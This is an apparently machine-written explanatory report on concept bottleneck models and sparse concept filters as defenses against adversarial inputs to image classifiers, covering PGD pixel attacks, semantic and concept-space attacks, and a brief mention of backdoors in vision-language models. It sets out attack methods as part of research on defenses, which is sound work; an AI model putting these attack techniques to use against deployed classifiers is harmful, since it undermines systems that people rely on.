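# Concept bottlenecks as a defense against adversarial inputs

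## Background: adversarial inputs, concept bottlenecks and the idea of filtering

A concept bottleneck is a neural network design that makes a model describe an input using a fixed list of human-readable properties, such as "striped wing" or "curved beak", and choose its answer from that description alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present form so that people could inspect and correct a model's reasoning. Other researchers have since tried it as a defense against adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err. The alteration to a bird photograph usually has nothing to do with wings or beaks, so a description of wings and beaks might leave it out. Researchers still dispute whether it does. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) reports that a bottleneck made models harder to fool with some attacks but easier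 to fool with attacks on the concept values themselves.

### Adversarial inputs and the pixel attack

A small change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, that a classifier labels correctly. After a minor change to the pixels, the classifier labels it "lacewing", an insect. The altered picture is an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define one as an input $x^{adv}$ that is very close to a natural input $x$ but that the model puts in a different, wrong class.

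"Very close" usually means that no single pixel value may change by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 8$ lets the attacker change every value at once, each by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. The allowed images form a box around $x$, which mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball. A pixel attack is a change $\delta$ that keeps the image inside this box and makes the model err.

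Finding such a change is an optimization problem, close to training in reverse. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where the loss measures how badly the model's answer on $x$ misses the true label $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss large. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), has three steps:

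1. Start from a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has left the box, then return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, with $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

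$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the method may have to pull it back to within 8 levels of its original value. The method needs the gradient, and therefore full access to the model.

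PGD became the default attack partly because of an experiment on how much the starting point matters. Researchers ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information.

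Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on attacked ones. An ordinary network in the same study read handwritten digits with 99.2% clean accuracy, and a one-step version of the attack reduced that to 6.4%. The best-known defense is adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because the result varies with the attack, a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

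Newer models have the same weakness. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes CLIP, a widely used model that places images and text in one shared space, as highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### The concept bottleneck model

An ordinary classifier goes from pixels to label in one trained piece. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) splits the route in two. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, the concepts are a vector $c$ of $k$ numbers, and the label is $y$. A concept predictor $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label head $f$ maps those to a predicted label:

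$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The head does not take $x$ as input. Converting an existing network only requires resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and adding a loss term that ties each unit to one named concept. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels, but at test time the model needs only the image. In their medical example, the model grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that concept's value and see how the grade changes.

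The security of a CBM depends a good deal on what the predictor passes to the head. For a yes-or-no concept, the predictor produces a raw score, which a squashing function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, call these probabilities soft concept labels when the model passes them on unchanged, and hard labels when it first rounds them to present or absent. A soft "striped wing" might be 0.83, which would round to a hard label of 1. Many CBMs for classification are soft in a broader sense. They feed the head the raw scores, because Koh and colleagues found that this worked better.

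The two parts can learn in different orders. Let $L_C$ be the loss on concepts and $L_Y$ the loss on labels.

- In sequential training, the predictor first learns to minimize $L_C$ alone. The head then learns to minimize $L_Y$, taking the finished predictor's outputs as its input.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count against the label.

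Koh and colleagues also tested an independent version, whose head is trained on the true concept labels and receives predicted ones only at test time. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, with nothing tying the "concept" layer to the named concepts. It approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows without limit. On the bird task they chose $\lambda = 0.01$ for the joint model. A low weight lets the predictor adjust its concept values to improve label prediction, and those values may then no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

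### The bird dataset

Most evidence on concept bottlenecks as a defense comes from a single dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). According to Caltech, it contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species, and every image is annotated with 312 binary attributes for features such as wing color, beak shape and back pattern.

The raw attributes are noisy. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow receives that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote. Later work on CBMs commonly uses the remaining 112 attributes.

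As a side effect, the vote gives all training images of a species identical concept labels, even when a branch hides the wing or when males and females differ. A predictor could therefore score well on these labels by recognizing the species and outputting its attributes, without using any information from the wing itself.

Caltech also warns that CUB images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to pretrain many vision networks, so a pretrained network may have been trained on some of the test images. This applies to the CBMs here, since Koh and colleagues built theirs on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

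### Purification

*Keep It Real* (2025) sorts defenses against adversarial inputs into architectural changes, adversarial training, and purification. A concept bottleneck counts as an architectural change, but if it works as a defense, it works in the same way as purification.

A purifier removes the attacker's changes from an input before the model classifies it. It is usually a function $P$ from images to images, placed in front of an existing classifier, as in *DBLP* (2025), a paper on faster purification. The purified image $P(x^{adv})$ should be close to the clean image $x$ and receive the right label. Purifiers are appealing because they don't require knowing the attack in advance, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) includes a comparison in which a network trained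 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 49.0% accuracy under such attacks and 4.8% under one that slightly warps the image.

DiffPure, the purifier built by Nie and colleagues, works at the pixel level. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds random noise to the suspect image, up to a chosen level $t^*$, and then uses the generator to remove it. Because the attacker's pattern is small and local, the added noise hides it, and the generator rebuilds a natural-looking picture from what remains. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. However, too much noise also hides the object the classifier needs to recognize. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they raised $t^*$, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

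In 2022, DiffPure reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The best adversarially trained model at the time, among those with the same network type and no extra training data, reached 65.2% robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) broke diffusion purifiers with an attack designed for them.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's pattern or push it in another direction. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) still works on pixels and tries to restore the relations between image patches, which adversarial noise distorts. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes CLIPure, which instead cleans CLIP's internal representation of the image by moving it toward values that are more probable for clean images.

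A list of concepts carries this a step further, and two things change. One is the standard for what to remove. The purifiers above ask what a clean image, or its representation, normally looks like. Snow on the ground looks perfectly natural, so a purifier of that kind has little reason to take it out. A concept filter asks what the task needs. Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues, in *SSCD*, start from exactly this case: snow is irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog, so a robust classifier should rely only on concepts that bear on the answer. (They rebuild the image's representation from a dictionary of such concepts and discard the rest.)

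The filter's output also changes. A pixel purifier returns a whole image, and the classifier then uses all of it, including whatever the purifier missed. The bird CBM reduces a color image of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, to 112 numbers. That reduction alone doesn't protect against attacks, because every bird classifier reduces the image to 200 species scores and pixel attacks still succeed. Any protection has to come from tying each of the 112 numbers to something visible in the picture.

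### The filtering hope and its two conditions

The hope is that a change affecting no relevant concept cannot alter the label. If an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a bird, the bird's beak and wings stay the same, so the description, and therefore the predicted species, should too.

Concept bottleneck models have outperformed a standard model when image backgrounds changed, which is somewhat encouraging, although the backgrounds were not chosen to defeat the model. Koh and colleagues cut the birds in the CUB dataset out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of place in training and shuffling the places at test time. The standard model mislabeled 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models mislabeled between 48% and 50%. Their explanation is that many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many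 backgrounds in training and the predictor is less likely to rely on the background. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift, and that they would not expect it from an arbitrary list of concepts.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, turn the hope into an argument. They model the CBM as a chain $X \to C \to Y$, in which the label depends on the input only through the concepts:

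$$P(Y \mid X, C) = P(Y \mid C).$$

They measure a model's vulnerability by the size of the gradient of its output with respect to its input, or how much the output changes when the pixels change slightly. For a CBM, the chain rule splits this gradient into a factor for $g$ and a factor for $f$. They argue that because $g$ discards irrelevant variation, the product must be smaller than the gradient of a model without the bottleneck.

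The last step is circular. The chain rule splits the gradient of every layered network in the same way, and Rasheed and colleagues themselves write the ordinary network as two stages. Naming the middle layer's units does not make either factor smaller. Only training could do that, and the algebra is not evidence that it did.

The head is a fixed function, so if it receives the same concept values before and after an attack, it must return the same label. But those values are the *predicted* concepts $\hat{c}$, and the hope concerns the *true* ones. The fact that the bird's beak has not changed implies that the head's input has not changed only if two conditions hold.

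For the defense to work, the concept predictor must identify concepts correctly under attack. It is a neural network that takes pixels as input, so PGD can target it. On clean CUB test images, Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of about 3.4% for the sequential model, or roughly four wrong concepts out of 112. This is less impressive than it looks, because only about one concept in ten is present in a typical image, so always answering "absent" would give an error of about 10%. The figure also covers only clean images, and Koh and colleagues note that predicted and true concepts are sure to align only if the predictor is accurate on all possible inputs. An attacker looks for inputs where it is wrong. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that such inputs exist. In one of their examples, an imperceptible change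 to a knee x-ray makes the predicted value for bone spurs very high while the predicted severity of the arthritis stays the same. They kept the label fixed because they wanted to corrupt the explanation, but an attacker who wants a different label could target the concepts that determine it.

**Only the concepts may pass through the bottleneck.** Suppose an attack moves the soft value for "striped wing" from 0.93 to 0.71. The wing still counts as striped, and a person reading the list would find no mistake, but the head receives a different number. Small shifts across 112 concepts can together change the predicted species. Rounding to hard values (0 or 1) removes these shifts, as long as no value crosses the threshold. Soft values can also carry information about the image that the true concepts do not contain, a problem that Lockhart and colleagues and others call leakage. When the concept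 list is too short for the task, Koh and colleagues suggest adding a direct connection from the input to the label alongside the bottleneck. That may recover the lost accuracy, but it also gives a pixel attack a way around the concepts.

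## Deciding which attacks the defense must stop

Before building a concept filter, a designer needs a threat model: a written statement of what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. It should fix what the attacker may change, by how much, and what must stay true of the input afterwards. Let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs the attacker can make from $x$, let $y^*(x)$ be the true label, and let $F$ be the whole model. The attacker succeeds by finding an $x'$ such that

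$$x' \in A(x), \qquad y^*(x') = y^*(x), \qquad F(x') \neq y^*(x').$$

Researchers who study pixel attacks usually assume that $y^*(x') = y^*(x)$, because a change of 8 brightness levels almost never alters what a picture shows. This condition is the hardest one to check for visible edits.

The threat model should also state what the attacker knows and wants. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls an attacker white-box if they know the model's architecture and weights, black-box if they can only submit inputs and read outputs, and grey-box if they have partial knowledge. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack).

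### Four attacks on one road sign

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) describes a no-entry sign by the attributes red, circle and slash. An attacker could try four ways to fool a CBM that identifies road signs from attributes like these.

| Attack | What happens to the no-entry sign | Limit on the attacker | What must stay true |
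|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on the label | Faint noise makes the model answer "speed limit" | At most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value | The sign looks the same |
| Attribute-level pixel attack | Faint noise turns the predicted color from red to blue | At most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value | The sign looks the same |
| Semantic attack | Snow appears on the ground behind the sign, and the model errs | A list of permitted edits and a maximum strength | The sign is legible and still means "no entry" |
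| Concept-space attack | The photograph stays as it is, but the value for "red" drops from 0.95 to 0.10 | A maximum number of concepts, or a maximum total shift | The photograph itself |

The two pixel attacks can use exactly the same images and differ only in the loss they maximize. For an attack on $m$ attributes with true values $a_1, \dots, a_m$, Chen and Zhao use the average loss on those attributes:

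$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L\big(P(A_k \mid x'),\, a_k\big).$$

A pixel attack on the label may need only to shift the soft values slightly, without making any concept wrong. An attribute-level attack tries to make particular attributes wrong, but the label may stay correct if the head can recognize the sign from its circle and slash. Label accuracy can therefore look better under an attribute-level attack than under one aimed at the label. When people rely on the explanation, attribute-level attacks, such as those by Sinha and colleagues that erase or introduce a concept, matter even if the label stays correct.

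An attack aimed at one attribute can change others too. On traffic signs, Chen and Zhao found that attacking any single attribute also sharply reduced accuracy on the others. They suggest that the network had learned shortcuts. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in their data is white, so the network may use the shape to predict the color. A designer who assumes that at most one attribute will be wrong needs to test that assumption.

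### How attackers make semantic edits

A semantic attack needs realistic edits and a way to search through them, and image generators can provide both. Many generators turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Changing the code can alter a face's age, pose or lighting, so an attacker can search over codes in much the same way that PGD searches over pixels.

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, did this to face recognition. A face recognition system compares a submitted photograph with one on file and accepts the pair if their similarity passes a threshold. The attacker in this threat model edits a digital photograph so that the system no longer recognizes the person, and in the main tests has full access to the recognizer and its defense. Their attack, BoundStyle, first finds a latent code $l$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the photograph almost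 exactly. It then takes up to 30 gradient steps to find a shift $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(G(l+\delta)),\, \phi(x_e)\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_2 \le \beta,$$

where $\phi$ extracts a face's features and $x_e$ is the photograph on file. The limit $\beta$ does the job that $\varepsilon$ does in a pixel attack. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, seven recognizers matched about 99% of unedited pairs. They matched 90% to 95% at $\beta = 1$ and about 46% on average at $\beta = 3$. The main edits made faces older or younger, changed the lighting or turned the head.

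StyleAT, the defense that goes with this attack, fine-tunes a recognizer on faces edited with a quick three-step version of BoundStyle at $\beta = 3$, along with some pixel perturbations. One recognizer's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 84.3% at $\beta = 2$ and from 39.5% to 50.7% at $\beta = 3$. On a second set of faces, the gain at $\beta = 3$ was less than one percentage point.

An attacker can also search for wording that makes an image generator produce pictures a classifier mislabels. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a template sentence about an animal, with blanks for its number, color, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. A genetic algorithm filled in the blanks, starting with 20 random prompts. It generated pictures from them with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, scored each prompt by how often a classifier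 mislabeled the results, and recombined the best prompts for up to eight generations. Across ten animals, the classifier mislabeled 84.7% of the final pictures, compared with 36.5% for random words and 4.1% for plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog". For dogs alone, the figures were 89.4%, 76.5% and 29.2%.

Words such as "foggy", "stretching" and "wearing clothes" came up often in the successful prompts. They also predicted errors on real photographs. The classifier mislabeled 42% of 50 pictures that Zhu and colleagues found by searching for such scenes, compared with 14% for random descriptions.

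Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, don't edit a picture at all. They generate a new picture of the same object, such as one particular corgi with long ears. (By "concept" they mean that individual dog, and not an attribute such as "long ears".) They start from five photographs of the corgi, use an image generator to make 30 more in varied scenes, and fine-tune a diffusion model on the enlarged set. The attack then samples pictures that are probable under two distributions at once:

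$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x)\, p_{\text{dis}}(x).$$

Here $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for pictures that look like this corgi, and $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for pictures that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class. Many different pictures show the same corgi, so the two distributions overlap more than they would if $p_{\text{dis}}$ were built around a single photograph. With full access to the classifier, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 97.8% of 780 pictures, compared with 59.2% for the version built on one photograph. The attack rarely made other classifiers rank the chosen class first.

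None of these three studies tested a concept bottleneck. In principle, fog and clothing should not affect one, since neither belongs on a list of concepts for telling dogs from cats. New pictures of the same corgi are a harder test. A change of pose can hide the ears or tail, so even a perfect concept predictor might pass different concept values to the classification head.

### Why pixel limits do not capture semantic attacks

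A single limit on how much each pixel may change cannot allow snow and also rule out a blank gray image. Snow can turn dark ground white, which changes many pixel values by well over 100 levels, far more than a limit of $\varepsilon = 8$ allows. At $\varepsilon = 128$, an attacker could replace any photograph with a uniform mid-gray rectangle, which has no correct label. The limit also cannot be applied to a newly generated picture of a corgi, because there is no original image to compare it with.

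Robustness to small pixel changes also does little against semantic edits. Shapira and colleagues found that adding pixel perturbations to training changed accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one percentage point in either direction. The pixel purifier DiffPure lowered accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 6 points, but raised it by up to 36.6 points under DiffPrivate, another face-editing attack. Shapira and colleagues attribute the gain to faint pixel noise that DiffPrivate adds alongside its visible edits. An attack that looks semantic may therefore be partly a pixel attack. One way to check is to compress the edited images as JPEGs, which removes much of the fine noise, and see whether the attack still works.

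### When an edit changes the true label

Some edits affect an attribute that the label depends on. Such an edit can change the true label if the attribute defines the label, but not if the attribute is only evidence for it.

Traffic rules define a no-entry sign by its appearance. If an attacker edits the picture to show a blue disc with a white arrow, it shows a different sign, so a model that changes its answer is correct and the defense doesn't need to stop the edit. But a crow painted white is still a crow, so a model that names another species is wrong, even if its concept predictor correctly reports white wings. Because of the majority vote on the CUB labels, the head is trained on few or no examples of white-winged crows. Better concept prediction cannot fix this. The head has to identify the bird despite one misleading attribute, which requires enough other attributes on the list.

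An edit can also remove the evidence for the correct label. If snow covers the face of the sign, the sign still means "no entry", but nobody could tell from the photograph. A workable rule is that the defense must stop an attack whenever a careful person, looking only at the edited image, would still give the original label.

By that rule, some published attack success rates overstate the problem. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants recognized about 85% of unedited matching pairs, 65% at $\beta = 1$ and 33% at $\beta = 3$. At that last setting, they did worse than the recognizers, so many of the recognizers' "errors" may involve faces that no longer look like the same person. Shapira and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test, but they also use it to train StyleAT, which may therefore teach a recognizer to match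 faces that most people would think belong to different people.

The other attacks involve the same tension. Zhu and colleagues added a term to their search that favors pictures resembling the named animal. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without. Zhang and colleagues' pictures scored 0.97 out of 1 in a user study on whether the original object was still recognizable. The score fell to 0.88 when the researchers selected the pictures that fooled the classifier most strongly.

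The "concept-space" attacks in *Interpretable but Fragile* change concept values inside an image generator, which then produces a new image for the classifier. This report classifies them as semantic attacks. The paper does not establish whether the true label stays the same after these changes. One of its tests flips five of 15 bird concepts at random and counts any change from the answer the models originally agreed on as a failure. A bird with five different features may well belong to another species, so the test measures a model's sensitivity to concept changes rather than its error rate.

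The designer also has to decide how specific the labels should be. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, define a semantic attack by a text that must stay true of the picture, such as "great white shark". They argue that an attacker who gets the classifier to answer "tiger shark" instead has achieved little. When they required the classifier's answer to fall outside a broader category, not just differ from the exact label, the success rate of one version of their attack fell from 69.7% to 55.4%. As evidence that each adversarial picture still fits its text, they also generate a close variant without the attack and count a success only if the classifier labels that variant correctly.

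### When an attacker can reach the concept values

A concept-space attack skips the concept predictor, which makes it easy to calculate. Suppose the label head is linear and gives class $i$ the score $w_i \cdot c + b_i$. If the true class $y$ leads a wrong class $t$ by a margin $m$, the shortest shift that makes the two scores equal is

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|}.$$

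Any slightly longer shift in that direction puts $t$ ahead of $y$. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, applied this formula to a CBM for 15 bird species with 312 attributes. The shift needed to change the answer had an average length of 0.46, compared with 1 for switching a single concept from absent to present. Spread evenly over all the attributes, a shift of 0.46 would move each value by less than 0.03, which a person checking the list would hardly notice.

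Sridhar presents this as an attack on input pixels, but the formula does not produce an image. If the concept shift $\delta$ can be at most $L$ times as long as the pixel change, the attacker must change the pixels by at least $\|\delta\|/L$. The change may need to be larger, and there may be no image that produces the required shift. The result shows that the label head is fragile, but a defense against attackers who can only upload photographs should be tested with a pixel attack on the whole model.

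Direct access is realistic when the system lets people overwrite concept values, as the radiologist could with the knee x-rays. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls this an intervention and allows it on any subset of the concepts. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), setting the value of "a sign that says barbershop" to zero corrects a wrong answer. An intervention can also make a correct answer wrong. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), editing the concepts changes a correct "grizzly bear" to "polar bear".

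The attacker could be a dishonest employee, someone with a stolen login or, if the concept predictor and the label head run on different machines, anyone who can alter the data passing between them. A concept filter cannot stop them because the change happens after the filter has run. The system needs ordinary security measures, such as access controls and a log of every correction. It can also cap the number of concepts a user may change, as *Measuring What Matters* (2026) does when it studies helpful corrections. Without a cap, an attacker could enter the complete description of another class. Someone who can tamper with training could plant a hidden trigger, as in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025). That attack needs a separate threat model.

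## Building a filter that rewrites an input as a sum of concepts

The bird CBM needed 112 concept labels for every training image. A designer can skip this labeling by building the filter on the image-and-text model CLIP. Its image encoder turns a photograph into a vector (512 numbers in a common version), and its text encoder turns a phrase such as "floppy ears" into another vector of the same size. Training moved the vectors of photographs and their captions closer together, so the phrase's vector can serve as a rough detector for floppy ears without concept labels.

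### From a photograph to a short list of concepts

The filter rebuilds the photograph's vector as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors. Engineers call this sparse coding because most of the weights are zero.

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $z$.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns every phrase on a list of concepts into a vector, which the filter scales to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $D$, the concept dictionary.
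3. An optimizer searches for a code $s$, with one weight per concept, so that the sum $Ds$ comes close to $z$. The residual $r$ is whatever the sum leaves out, so $z = Ds + r$.
4. A label head classifies the photograph from $s$ alone and discards $r$.

The optimizer in step 3 solves

$$\min_s \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - Ds\|_2^2 + \lambda \|s\|_1.$$

The squared term measures the residual, so it shrinks as the fit improves. The term $\|s\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective favors using few concepts with small weights. If all the concept vectors were perpendicular, each concept's weight would be its match with $z$ minus $\lambda$, and any concept whose result was zero or below would be dropped. Real concept vectors overlap, so the weight of each concept also depends on the weights of the others.

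*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) built such a decomposition with a general dictionary. The dictionary contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images used to train many versions of CLIP. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors cluster in separate regions, so SpLiCE subtracts each group's average from its vectors before comparing them. It also allows no negative weights, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. With $\lambda$ at about 0.2 to 0.3, SpLiCE assigned most images between 5 and 20 concepts. It represented photographs of curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

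SpLiCE is a tool for explaining CLIP, and its tests did not include attacks, but one comes close to what a defense needs. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the codes of celebrity portraits. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Deleting a concept from the code can therefore remove much of one property with little effect on another.

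SSCD, the defense by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a narrower dictionary. A language model lists visual concepts that matter for the task, and a linear head classifies the sparse code. SpLiCE's vocabulary can give snow its own weight, but SSCD's dictionary should have no entry for snow, so the design relies on snow ending up in $r$. Nguyen and colleagues argue theoretically that sparse coding can separate irrelevant content this way. They also report that SSCD compared favorably with other methods in robust accuracy against semantic attacks on ImageNet, although their abstract gives no figure for the advantage.

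Both methods assume that CLIP's vector for an image is roughly the sum of the vectors for its concepts, so that a dog in snow is close to "dog" plus "snow". Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and rebuilding the canvas's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction. That leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained, even though the experimenters knew which two pictures were on the canvas. A dog with snow on and around it is probably harder to separate into concepts than two pictures in opposite corners.

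### Where an irrelevant edit ends up

As a small example of when the filter works, take a three-dimensional space with two relevant concepts, "floppy ears" at $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and "white fur" at $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap considerably. A photograph of a brown dog has the vector $z = 0.8\,d_1$. Without a penalty, its code is (0.8, 0).

Suppose an attacker adds a fence, which moves $z$ by 0.5 along (0, 0, 1). That direction is perpendicular to both concepts, so the code stays at (0.8, 0) and the whole change goes into $r$.

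Now suppose the attacker adds snow instead, which moves $z$ by the same distance along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Snow is just as irrelevant as the fence, but its direction overlaps with "white fur". The new vector is (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), and the closest that the two concepts can come to it is

$$0.575\,d_1 + 0.375\,d_2 = (0.8,\; 0.3,\; 0).$$

The code now contains white fur, although the dog is brown. Its weight on floppy ears is also too low, because $d_2$ points partly in the direction of $d_1$ and takes some of its weight. A stronger edit, of length 0.67 or more, would give white fur more weight than floppy ears.

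A larger penalty can remove the false concept. If the weight on $d_2$ is zero, the weight on $d_1$ is $0.8 - \lambda$, and the match between $d_2$ and the remainder is $0.6\lambda + 0.24$. The optimizer keeps the weight on $d_2$ at zero only if this match is at most $\lambda$, which requires $\lambda \ge 0.6$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Code of the clean photograph | Code after the snow edit |
|---|---|---|
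| 0 | (0.80, 0) | (0.575, 0.375) |
| 0.2 | (0.60, 0) | (0.45, 0.25) |
| 0.4 | (0.40, 0) | (0.325, 0.125) |
| 0.6 | (0.20, 0) | (0.20, 0) |

At $\lambda = 0.6$, the snow has no effect on the code, but the weight for floppy ears falls to a quarter of its original value, and weaker concepts would vanish. A vector of length 1 can have at most two perpendicular concepts with weights above 0.6, so a photograph made up of ten concepts would lose nearly all of them.

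An edit can thus be irrelevant to the label and still overlap with the concepts that determine it. Only the part of an edit that is perpendicular to every relevant concept is certain to end up in $r$. A designer can estimate this overlap in advance by embedding a list of likely edits, such as "snow", "fog" and "night", and computing their dot products with the concepts in the dictionary.

A possible remedy is to give snow its own entry in the dictionary and have the label head ignore it. With $d_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ added, the unpenalized code becomes (0.8, 0, 0.5), and floppy ears and white fur return to their correct values. With a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, white fur gets a false weight of 0.02, compared with 0.31 when snow has no entry. The designer has to think of snow beforehand, but a general vocabulary like SpLiCE's already includes many such words.

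*Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022), an earlier paper by two members of the SSCD team and a third author, explicitly models an attacked signal as a clean signal plus a perturbation and recovers both. The classifier receives the clean signal, and the perturbation shows which type of attack produced it.

### Choosing the dictionary

A dictionary can fail by leaving out something the task needs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, put a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose the images really vary along some set of true concepts $C^*$, and the best attempt to build $C^*$ out of the fixed dictionary misses by at least $\delta$. Let $A$ hold the vectors of all the images and $Z^*$ the true concept weights. Then no choice of weights $Z$ can rebuild the images with an error below

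$$\min_Z \|A - ZD^\top\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta,$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is roughly how strongly the images vary along their least prominent combination of concepts. If a bird dictionary omits "webbed feet", some of that information goes into $r$ along with the snow. The rest may turn up as weight on a similar concept, such as "orange feet".

Zhao and colleagues apply this result to SpLiCE, but it is better suited to small dictionaries. SpLiCE has 15,000 concept vectors in a space of 512 dimensions. If they span that space, as so many vectors very likely do, every true concept is exactly a weighted sum of them, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is trivial. SpLiCE's reconstruction errors must come mainly from its requirement that the weights be few and non-negative.

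The same arithmetic is a problem for SSCD, which can use the residual to detect an attack only if the dictionary cannot rebuild every vector. Any 512 independent concepts can rebuild every 512-dimensional vector, and a list of the features that distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes would probably be longer than that. With such a list, the other concepts can encode snow even if it is left off, so SSCD has to rely mostly on the penalty to keep snow out of the code.

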